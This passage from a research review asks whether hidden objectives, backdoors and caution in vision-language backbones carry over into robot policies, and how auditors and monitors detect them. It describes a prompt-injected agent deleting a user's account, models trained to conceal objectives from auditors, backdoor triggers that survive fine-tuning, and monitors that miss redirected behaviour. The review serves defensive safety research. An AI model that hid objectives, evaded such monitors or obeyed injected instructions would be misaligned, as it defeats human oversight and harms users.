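Some researchers doubt that safe action can come from a model's weights at all. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the harm in a dangerous text is in the text itself, whereas the harm in an action often depends on what the user has authorised. If $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ exercises and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the action must satisfy

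$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

Even a policy that inherited perfect knowledge of hazards often couldn't see who is allowed to do what. Two patients might ask a hospital robot for the same bottle of pills, and nothing in the camera image would show which of them has a prescription. Li and Zhao conclude that a separate system should check each action against an explicit list of permissions. Their evidence comes from software agents, but the argument applies to robots too.

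This doesn't explain the failures in HazardArena, though. The fork and the socket were in the instruction and the image, so the policy had the information it needed. Permissions are also unlikely to list every hazard. Someone who allows a robot to tidy the kitchen has not considered each object it might put on the stove, so some part of the system has to recognise that a power bank doesn't belong there. Li and Zhao leave open how to specify authority for open-ended tasks.

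One of their examples even suggests that weights can hold useful judgement. An agent found a request hidden in retrieved content to demonstrate a deletion feature by removing a user's account. The original model refused. A version trained to resist such attacks deleted the account and complied with 78% of similar attacks. The original model had no list of permissions either, but its training evidently made it cautious about deleting accounts.

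A separate VLM, rather than the policy's own backbone, can watch the scene and block dangerous actions, as the judge in HazardArena does. But that judge missed every hazard to property and took about three seconds per query. Li and colleagues warn that such delays can make a correct decision useless when a robot has only milliseconds to react.

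## Whether hidden objectives and planted behaviours carry over

A robot policy may encode the fact that a request is harmful and carry it out anyway, in which case the developer has not inherited the backbone's caution in any useful way. The same failure would be welcome if the backbone had a hidden objective, because that objective might not reach the robot's actions either. There is almost no direct evidence on whether hidden objectives carry over. Most of what researchers know comes from planted behaviours, which are easier to measure, and from audits of language models deliberately trained to hide something.

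### Cues, triggers and goals

Spurious features, planted behaviours and hidden objectives can all produce unwanted actions, but they differ in three ways.

| | What sets it off | How widely it acts | Does it steer towards an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature | A cue that predicted the right answer in some training data | Wherever the cue appears | No |
| Planted behaviour | A trigger that someone chose | Only where the trigger appears | Usually not |
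| Hidden objective | Any situation that offers a chance to advance the goal | Across many kinds of situation | Yes |

One can test whether a model steers towards an outcome by changing the circumstances so that its usual action no longer produces that outcome. A robot that drops whatever it is holding when it sees a red dot will do so over a tiled floor or a sofa. A robot with the objective of breaking cups would drop a cup over the tiles, but if it were over the sofa it would carry the cup away first.

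Some cases are harder to classify. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector for planted behaviours in robot policies and tests it on three. One disrupts the task, another opens the gripper at the wrong moment, and the third makes the robot pursue a different goal whenever a particular box is in view. In the third case, the robot approaches and grasps objects much as it would in an ordinary task, so its response is goal-directed. But it follows its instructions when the box is absent, so this is a planted behaviour rather than a hidden objective. Such behaviour can be difficult to notice. An anomaly detector called ReDiffuser caught every run in which a trigger disrupted the task, but only 15% of the runs in which the box redirected the robot.

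The other hard case is a language model that Anthropic researchers built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. One could describe this model as having about 50 separate habits, each with its own trigger. For example, it adds chocolate when it writes a recipe, and gives a country's population in brackets when it mentions the country.

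The best evidence for a single objective is that the training generalised. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B and left five of the flaws out of the training that rewarded exploitation. The model still came to exploit those five more often. They also found an internal feature that was active during many of the habits, including needless decimal places and film recommendations. However, the model had already learned that the five flaws existed, which may explain part of the generalisation. A version trained with a different method did not generalise and looks more like a collection of habits.

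### What an inherited objective would require

A policy has inherited a hidden objective if its actions promote that objective across situations, and a matched control built on a backbone without the objective does not act this way. For this to happen, four conditions have to hold:

- The backbone's representation of the objective survives training on actions.
- The new output can express the objective.
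- The policy meets situations in which the objective applies.
- Later training does not penalise it.

The representation could plausibly survive because many developers try to preserve their backbones. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes blocking gradients from the action head as an emerging trend. In *Actions as Language* (2025), Hancock, Wu and colleagues describe movements in ordinary words so that robot training resembles what the VLM already does. They can then use LoRA alone, which changes the backbone very little.

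The main objection is that many finished policies have been through much more disruptive training. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) argues that training only on actions gradually distorts the backbone's links between images and words. In its tests, policies told to pick up an absent object tended to grasp the only object on the table. Developers who protect the backbone at first may also stop doing so later. *τ0-VLA* (2026) blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone in the first stage of training, lets them through in the second, and then fine-tunes the policy for each task.

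Some objectives are easier to express in a robot's movements than others. Adding chocolate to recipes has no obvious counterpart in arm movements, but favouring one company's products does, since a robot can pick up that company's bottle instead of another. Some designs also tie words closely to movements. Hancock and colleagues' policy produces its actions as language, and *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* adds a training term that links the model's language predictions to its actions.

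But a policy's movements may depend very little on the parts of the backbone that process language. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded at 44.6% of simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received them. According to *APT*, a new action expert can learn to predict movements from images alone because each demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction. Even when a policy writes out a plan, it can pursue a different subgoal from the one in the plan, as *Do What You Say* (2025) points out. An objective might therefore influence what the policy writes without influencing what the robot does, or the reverse.

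Language models show most clearly that a hidden behaviour needs a suitable situation to appear. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator using ordinary chat identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because the model treated everyone else normally. A robot that works in thousands of homes will meet far more situations than it did in testing, though few of them may be relevant. For example, one of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and a robot unloading a dishwasher has no occasion for it. But tests that never present a relevant situation can't show that the objective is absent.

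The last condition concerns the later training data. As we saw with Baines and colleagues' model, values from earlier training can persist when the new examples are compatible with them. Robot demonstrations don't provide evidence for or against most objectives, so training on them may leave those objectives unchanged.

Yet demonstrations can penalise an objective that nobody has noticed. Suppose a backbone makes a policy favour one brand of drink, so that it picks that brand with probability $q$ when either bottle would do. If the human demonstrators pick each brand half the time, the average loss on these choices is

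$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log q - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q)$$

This is 1.20 at $q = 0.9$ and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, so training pushes the policy towards indifference. Training can do so only if the demonstrations include such choices, and instructions usually name the object to pick up. But a few conflicting examples may be enough, as they were with Baines and colleagues' model.

### How often planted behaviours survive

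Researchers can use planted behaviours to measure how well a behaviour survives training on new data that neither contain the trigger nor penalise the response. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, on nine text-classification tasks such as detecting spam and judging reviews. Three versions had different planted behaviours, and an ordinary BERT served as a matched control. The table gives the attack success rate, which is how often the triggers work, averaged over the nine tasks.

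| Starting model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with repair |
|---|---|---|
| No planted behaviour | 11% | Not applicable |
| Planted behaviour A | 45% | 11% |
| Planted behaviour B | 90% | 10% |
| Planted behaviour C | 91% | 11% |

The control scores above zero, presumably because adding an odd word to a sentence sometimes changes a classifier's answer anyway. Subtracting its score leaves an inherited effect of about 34 points for behaviour A and 80 for C. Results vary a lot around these averages. Behaviour A almost disappeared after fine-tuning on film reviews (11%, against 9% for the control) but worked 88% of the time after fine-tuning on offensive language, where the control scored 31%.

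Measurements inside BERT suggest why new layers still respond to the trigger. In a model with a planted behaviour, the activations for different texts containing the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.69 for texts without it. The trigger therefore produces nearly the same activation vector $h^*$ whatever the rest of the text says. A new linear head with weights $W$ and bias $b$ then computes

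$$W h^* + b$$

for every one of these texts and gives them all the same label. Nobody has to train the head to respond to the trigger.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, found that a planted behaviour can carry over even to unrelated tasks. They started with versions of BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5 that gave almost any film review containing a trigger word the same label, positive in some versions and negative in others. They then froze each backbone and trained a new head for another task, using data without planted examples. In one task, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, a BERT-based classifier put about 6% of ordinary entries under "animal", but 99.88% of entries containing the trigger.

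The resulting label was sometimes related to the original one. When the planted response was to label news as "business", triggered encyclopedia entries were labelled "company", and "sports" became "athlete". But "science and technology" became "animal". An unusual internal state carried over, and the new head mapped it to one of its own labels. Because the backbone was frozen, the experiment doesn't show that this state would survive full fine-tuning. It does suggest that something a robot policy inherits could affect its movements in a way that has little to do with the original behaviour.

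Zhao and colleagues use the same internal signature for detection. Their method searches for words that make a model's activations collapse together, and it found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 models with planted behaviours. It missed some triggers, with recall between 77% and 86% for those made of whole words. To repair a model, they train it on ordinary examples with the discovered triggers added and the correct labels kept. As the table shows, this reduced all three planted behaviours to about the level of the control. A defender needs full access to the weights and some clean text but doesn't need to know the triggers in advance.

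### Planted responses in VLMs and robots

Ordinary fine-tuning has even less predictable results in VLMs, which are closer to the backbones of robot policies. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL that produce a fixed phrase when an image contains a trigger. They tested six kinds of planted response and continued training the models on clean data.

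| Model and task | How often the trigger worked after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 28% to 98% |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 88% to 99% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 5% to 96% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 0% to 94% |

On questions, five of Qwen3-VL's six planted responses fell to 7% or less, but the fine-tuning also damaged the model, in one case cutting its score on ordinary questions from 84% to 9%. A developer can't count on clean fine-tuning to remove a planted response, or to leave the rest of the model intact when it does.

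The proposed repair compares two changes in the weights. One is the change $\Delta W$ between the original model and the suspect one. The other comes from briefly fine-tuning the original on 64 clean examples. Most of the main directions in the two changes lie within 30 degrees of each other, but a few in the suspect model are almost at right angles to anything in the clean one. If the columns of $D$ are those directions, the repaired weights are

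$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top$$

This lowered the rate to 0% for every planted response in the table, usually with little loss of general performance. But it requires trustworthy original weights. In these experiments, the planted response came from later fine-tuning, mostly of the small module that connects the image encoder to the language model. A robot developer who downloads a VLM that already has a planted behaviour has no clean version to compare it with.

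*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that behaviours planted in VLAs persisted at high rates after clean fine-tuning. These behaviours were planted in the VLAs themselves, not in the VLMs they were built on.

Robot policies can also be monitored while they run. The detector in *TMT* learns what a policy's internal activations look like in runs without a trigger, both at the input and from one layer to the next, and raises an alarm when they deviate. The researchers fitted it on three simulated tasks and tested it on others.

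| Planted behaviour | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

The detector doesn't require information about the trigger, but it uses an earlier incident on a familiar task to select which layers to monitor. Without the component that monitors those layers, it would have caught only 15.2% of the gripper runs. The researchers also retrained the policies to behave the same way with and without the trigger. Success on the original tasks with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%. This retraining does require examples with the trigger.

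This is the closest thing to an audit of a robot policy, but it would be poorly suited to finding a hidden objective. The detector learns from ordinary runs, which it treats as safe. If an objective shaped all of the policy's behaviour, those runs would already include its effects, and the detector would learn to treat them as normal.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

To test whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a language model, Marks and colleagues gave the model described earlier to four teams that didn't know what it had been trained to do. Between them, the teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, their success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the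 team without this access failed.

This seriously limits audits of downloaded backbones, since developers often release a model's weights without its training data. Asking the model directly may not help either. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an automated system to question their replica, it almost never revealed its objective. They also tried two methods that Marks and colleagues had used to obtain relevant information. Having the model write the user's next message had worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant with strange habits had worked in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replica.

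The internal feature they found is more encouraging, because they found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, which others had trained on the original Llama rather than on the altered model. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. No team of auditors worked on the replica, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't already know the objective would have recognised that the feature mattered.

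*AuditBench* compares audit methods on a larger scale. Its investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The table shows how some of the tools affected the success rate.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
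| A helper model sets up chats in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the start of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Results of automated tests for misconduct | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations, although the auditor must be able to control the format of the model's input. Tools that examine activations also helped in some cases. On one model, for example, the investigator identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, while one of the text-based methods reached 15.

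How the researchers trained the models affected success as much as their choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All the behaviours came from narrow, deliberate fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually over a long training run. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, are also closer to habits than to objectives.

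### Audits after a backbone becomes a policy

Non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no attempt to use these tools on a backbone's hidden objective after the backbone had been turned into a robot policy. The best methods in AuditBench would be hard to transfer, since a policy that outputs only movements can't continue a text or write a user's next message. Even if a policy still produces text, its answers may not reveal the objective behind its actions.

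Methods that examine activations look more promising. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama was still informative when applied to a fine-tuned version, so one trained on a VLM might also work on the policy built from it. But robot training may change the activations much more than that fine-tuning did. Auditing the VLM before it is turned into a policy would avoid this problem, but it can't show whether anything found will affect the robot.

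The same searches found no experiment that gives a backbone an objective, turns the backbone into an action policy and tests whether the objective carries over. A harmless version of this experiment could use an invented brand of drink. One VLM would have the objective of getting people to use the brand, and would promote it in conversation in many ways. The control would be the same VLM with an equal amount of extra training on the brand's products and labels but no objective. Both backbones would then recognise the bottles, so familiarity alone could not explain a difference in behaviour.

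The researchers would train a policy from each VLM on the same demonstrations, none of which include the brand. They could then put one of the brand's bottles and a rival's on a table and ask the robot to bring a drink. The inherited effect would be the difference in how often the two policies choose the brand.

The robot might choose the brand's bottle because it is drawn to the label, so this preference alone would not establish an objective. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers could ask the robot to throw one bottle away. A robot drawn to the label would tend to throw away the brand's bottle, while a robot with the objective would throw away the rival's. They could also put an obstacle in front of the brand's bottle and check whether the robot finds a way around it.

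If neither policy favoured the brand, further tests could show which condition had failed:

- **Survival.** Probe for the objective after each stage of training. A recipe with separate stages, like that of *τ0-VLA*, would show whether it disappears when the action expert's gradients first reach the backbone or during the final fine-tuning.
- **Expression.** Train another policy on demonstrations that openly favour the brand, to confirm that the robot can learn to tell the bottles apart and act on the difference.
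- **Situations.** Vary the requests and scenes, because the objective might affect only some kinds of choice.
- **Later training.** Add demonstrations in which people choose the rival's bottle, and measure how many it takes to remove a preference that did carry over.

The experiment would need many training runs. Suppose the rate at which policies choose the brand has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds for the same backbone. It would then take about 16 policies per backbone to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points between backbones, at the usual 5% significance level.

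## Traits passed between models that share a pretrained start

A policy can also pick up an unwanted trait from later training data that another model produced. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Sometimes the student picks up one of the teacher's preferences even though the outputs have no apparent connection to that preference. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

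*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A language model is given a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, saying that it loves cats. The model then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune an unmodified copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy may answer "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

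Similar conditions arise when a developer builds several policies on the same pretrained network and uses one to generate training data for another. Deleting every mention of a trait from that data might not stop the trait from spreading.

### Why imitation can move an unrelated trait

The usual explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights $\theta_0$. The teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ produces the preference. This changes the teacher's answer to a question by about $x \cdot \Delta$, where $x$ lists how sensitive the answer is to each weight. The student starts with the same sensitivities. If it trains to match the teacher's answers under squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, its first step is

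$$\eta F \Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[x x^\top\big]$$

averaged over the training questions. This step can't point away from the teacher's change, because

$$\Delta \cdot F\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[(x \cdot \Delta)^2\big] \ge 0$$

The value is positive whenever the preference has changed the teacher's answers to those questions. The student then moves partly in the teacher's direction, which can also change the student's answers to questions outside the training data.

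For example, suppose a model has two weights, $w$, and its answer is $w \cdot x$, with $x = (2, 1)$ for a question about numbers and $x = (0, 1)$ for a question about owls. The shared starting weights are $(1, 0)$, so the answers are 2 and 0. A developer trains the teacher on the owl question until it answers 1, which moves its weights to $(1, 1)$. The teacher's answer to the number question also rises, from 2 to 3.

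The student trains only on the number question, with 3 as the correct answer. Gradient descent moves its weights in the direction (2, 1) and stops at (1.4, 0.2), where the answer is 3. Its answer to the owl question has risen from 0 to 0.2, although it never trained on that question. If the data also include a second number question with $x = (2, 0)$, which the teacher still answers with 2, the only weights that fit both answers are (1, 1), so the student acquires the whole preference.

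A second student has a different backbone, for which the first number question has $x = (2, -1)$, and everything else is the same. Before training, it gives the same answers as the first student to all three questions. After training on the teacher's two number answers, its weights are (1, −1) and its answer to the owl question is −1, so training on the same data has produced the opposite preference. Two separately pretrained networks might still have similar sensitivities, so this argument doesn't rule out transfer between them.

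In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive the same first step for language models, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. The teacher's trait is a single known vector added to its activations, and the student learns only a vector of the same kind, so the researchers can directly measure how much of the trait the student recovers.

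The first step aligned poorly with the teacher's vector, but repeated steps corrected this. After $k$ steps, the theory predicts that the student has recovered a share

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the teacher's change along a direction with strength $\lambda$ in $F$. Ten steps recover 65% if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 1% if it is 0.001. When students could see the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, a few hundred number sequences were enough for near-perfect recovery. Students that saw only the sampled numbers fell well short even with tens of thousands. Sampling adds noise, and the long training needed to recover weak directions amplifies the noise in them. In this setting, the extra data mainly average out the noise.

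### How much a shared start adds

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether models must share a pretrained start for traits to pass between them. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number sequences. They measured the probability that a student gave to the animal in 50 similar sentences.

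Each student had a matched control with the same starting model and training settings, but the control learned from numbers generated by the teacher's base model, which had not been given a preference. A student counted as showing transfer only if its probability was higher than that of every control for the same pair of models and the same animal, across all training settings. The gain in the table is the student's probability minus that of its matched control.

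| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is not necessary for traits to transfer. Of the 26,879 students that shared neither property with their teachers, 5,010 beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, the count would have exceeded 586 only 5% of the time. But transfer was far stronger when teacher and student started from the same pretrained model, as two policies built on one backbone do. Models that share only their initial random weights have already diverged during pretraining.

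The medians leave out students that didn't beat every control, so 0.8 points overstates the typical gain between unrelated models. The results also depend on the animal. For dogs alone, the median was 49.0 points within the same model and 5.6 points between models that shared neither property. One student in the latter group gained 61.1 points.

In OLMo, a family of open models with 1 billion weights, 86% of students built on the same model as their teacher beat every control, with a median gain of 9.6 points. In the other pairs, 37% to 48% of students did, with median gains of 2.1 to 3.4 points. Sharing only the random starting weights gave no detectable advantage. Preferences also passed between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes earlier evidence that traits can cross between models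 when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects.

Tang and colleagues found that sharing a model with the teacher did not consistently increase transfer when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text. This test is less clearly subliminal, because the teacher assigns a probability to the animal's name even where the text never mentions it. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

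### What number frequencies carry

To find out how the numbers transmit a preference, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies. They replaced every number in the base model's own sequences with a random draw from those counts. The new sequences kept the teacher's number frequencies but had no connection to the prompt or to neighbouring numbers. They preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, depending on the animal and the version of the model, and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

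Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers reassigned the same frequencies to other numbers of the same length, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. But the percentages for Pythia probably overstate how much of the transfer frequencies alone explain, because the artificial replies had about ten numbers each, while the teachers' real replies averaged little more than one. For the dog preference in Pythia-160M, artificial replies with ten random draws preserved 62% of the transfer, and those with a single draw preserved 29%.

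Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect. In those models, the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt seems to matter more.

### Competing explanations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference. This account also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector to the original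 model never made it choose the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the result depended on how they gave the teacher its preference. When they used a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector. When they used a system prompt, the student acquired the preference, but no such vector appeared. The studies used different reference vectors, which could explain part of the conflict with Blank and colleagues. Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt itself caused, while Hadley and Gultepe used activations from requests to describe each animal. But the choice of reference can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector on the prompted teacher's numbers and failed to learn the preference that way.

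They propose that the link between an animal and certain numbers is an accident of the network's weights, and that it can affect the student because the student shares those weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is good evidence that meaningful associations between animals and numbers aren't needed. They also argue that teacher and student must share their initial weights, but the transfer between separately initialised Pythia models contradicts this.

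Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that related traits often behave alike, which purely accidental links would also fail to explain. A teacher told that its favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, another trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4% a closely related trait did. A developer who checks a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss much of the effect.

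Some researchers look for the signal in the data instead. One proposal is that certain tokens are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also raises the probability of an unrelated number. Another is that the signal lies at the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Both proposals concern which outputs carry the trait, so they could be compatible with a steering vector in the student. Zhao and Zhong compared how well several measures predicted the pattern of transfer in 12 settings. In every setting, the effect of adding the teacher's vector to the original model was a better predictor than the similarity of the teachers' number probabilities. Measures based on entangled tokens were mostly weak predictors.

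Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA. The preference for cats transferred best at LoRA rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64. Both became weaker at much higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the wording around the task. At rank 32, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with an original rate of 8.9%.

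Tang and colleagues transferred preferences for dogs and lions to Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't necessary for transfer. They used plain gradient descent, which contradicts Blank and colleagues' conclusion that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser. With AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, full fine-tuning produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates. The successful runs also made the students noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The conditions for transfer may therefore be narrow in practice, although earlier work that Tang and colleagues cite found transfer under full fine-tuning with much more data.

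### From numbers to images

A trait learned from text can also change how a model represents images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) told teacher copies of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to each love one of 35 things, including animals, colours and art styles. They generated 100,000 number sequences from each teacher and trained student models on them, using LoRA in the language model and leaving the vision encoder unchanged.

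They then showed the students 160 unrelated images and measured whether the activations had moved towards those for pictures of the trait. The activations moved in that direction in 53 of 56 students. For animals and colours, the shift averaged 5.44% of the distance between the activations for pictures of the trait and those for pictures of other things in the same category. Adding a single constant vector to the original model's activations produced a larger shift, which fits the steering-vector account.

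The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B is also the text encoder for an image generator, Qwen-Image. When the researchers replaced the original encoder with a student model that favoured a particular animal, the generator drew that animal more often. For example, the prompt "A spotted animal." produced leopards 9.4 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 16.7. For colours, patterns and art styles, the increase was at most 0.8 points. A trait can therefore alter a model's representations without much changing what another network does with them.

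The students mainly picked up the teacher's subject, and they picked up its attitude to that subject much less reliably. Students of a teacher told to hate cats also made the generator draw more cats. In text, they named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

Amjith and colleagues could often identify the trait from the change in a student's weights. They ranked 12,688 English words by how strongly the LoRA correction wrote along each word's direction in the original model. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. Such a check could help a developer who has the original weights but not the data used to train the student. But it tests for individual words or short phrases, so a more complicated objective would be harder to find.

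### Limits and the missing robot test

The evidence comes mostly from small models and simple preferences. Tang and colleagues' most detailed experiments used a model with 160 million weights, and most of the other studies used models with 2 to 9 billion. Nearly all the traits were favourite animals, colours or similar things. Amjith and colleagues cite work in which planted behaviours also transferred, but leave open whether social biases would pass from text to images in the same way.

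A search of preprints found no test of subliminal learning in a robot policy. The image-generation result is the closest analogy, since an action expert also takes a VLM's activations as input. But Qwen-Image received the altered text encoder without further training. An action expert usually trains together with its backbone, so it could learn to ignore a small shift.

The shared-start argument applies most directly when a developer fine-tunes both teacher and student from the same finished VLA. If the developer instead gives each policy its own randomly initialized action head, the two share only their backbone, and the same change in the backbone could affect their movements differently, as in the example with two backbones. Demonstrations recorded from people don't raise the shared-start problem, because no teacher network produced them.

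To test for transfer, researchers could train a VLA to prefer red cups and have it record demonstrations of wiping a table with no cups in view. They would then train two copies of the original VLA, one on these demonstrations and the other, as a control, on demonstrations from the original VLA. Finally, they would offer each copy a red cup and a blue one. Repeating the comparison with students built on a different backbone would show how much the shared start contributes.
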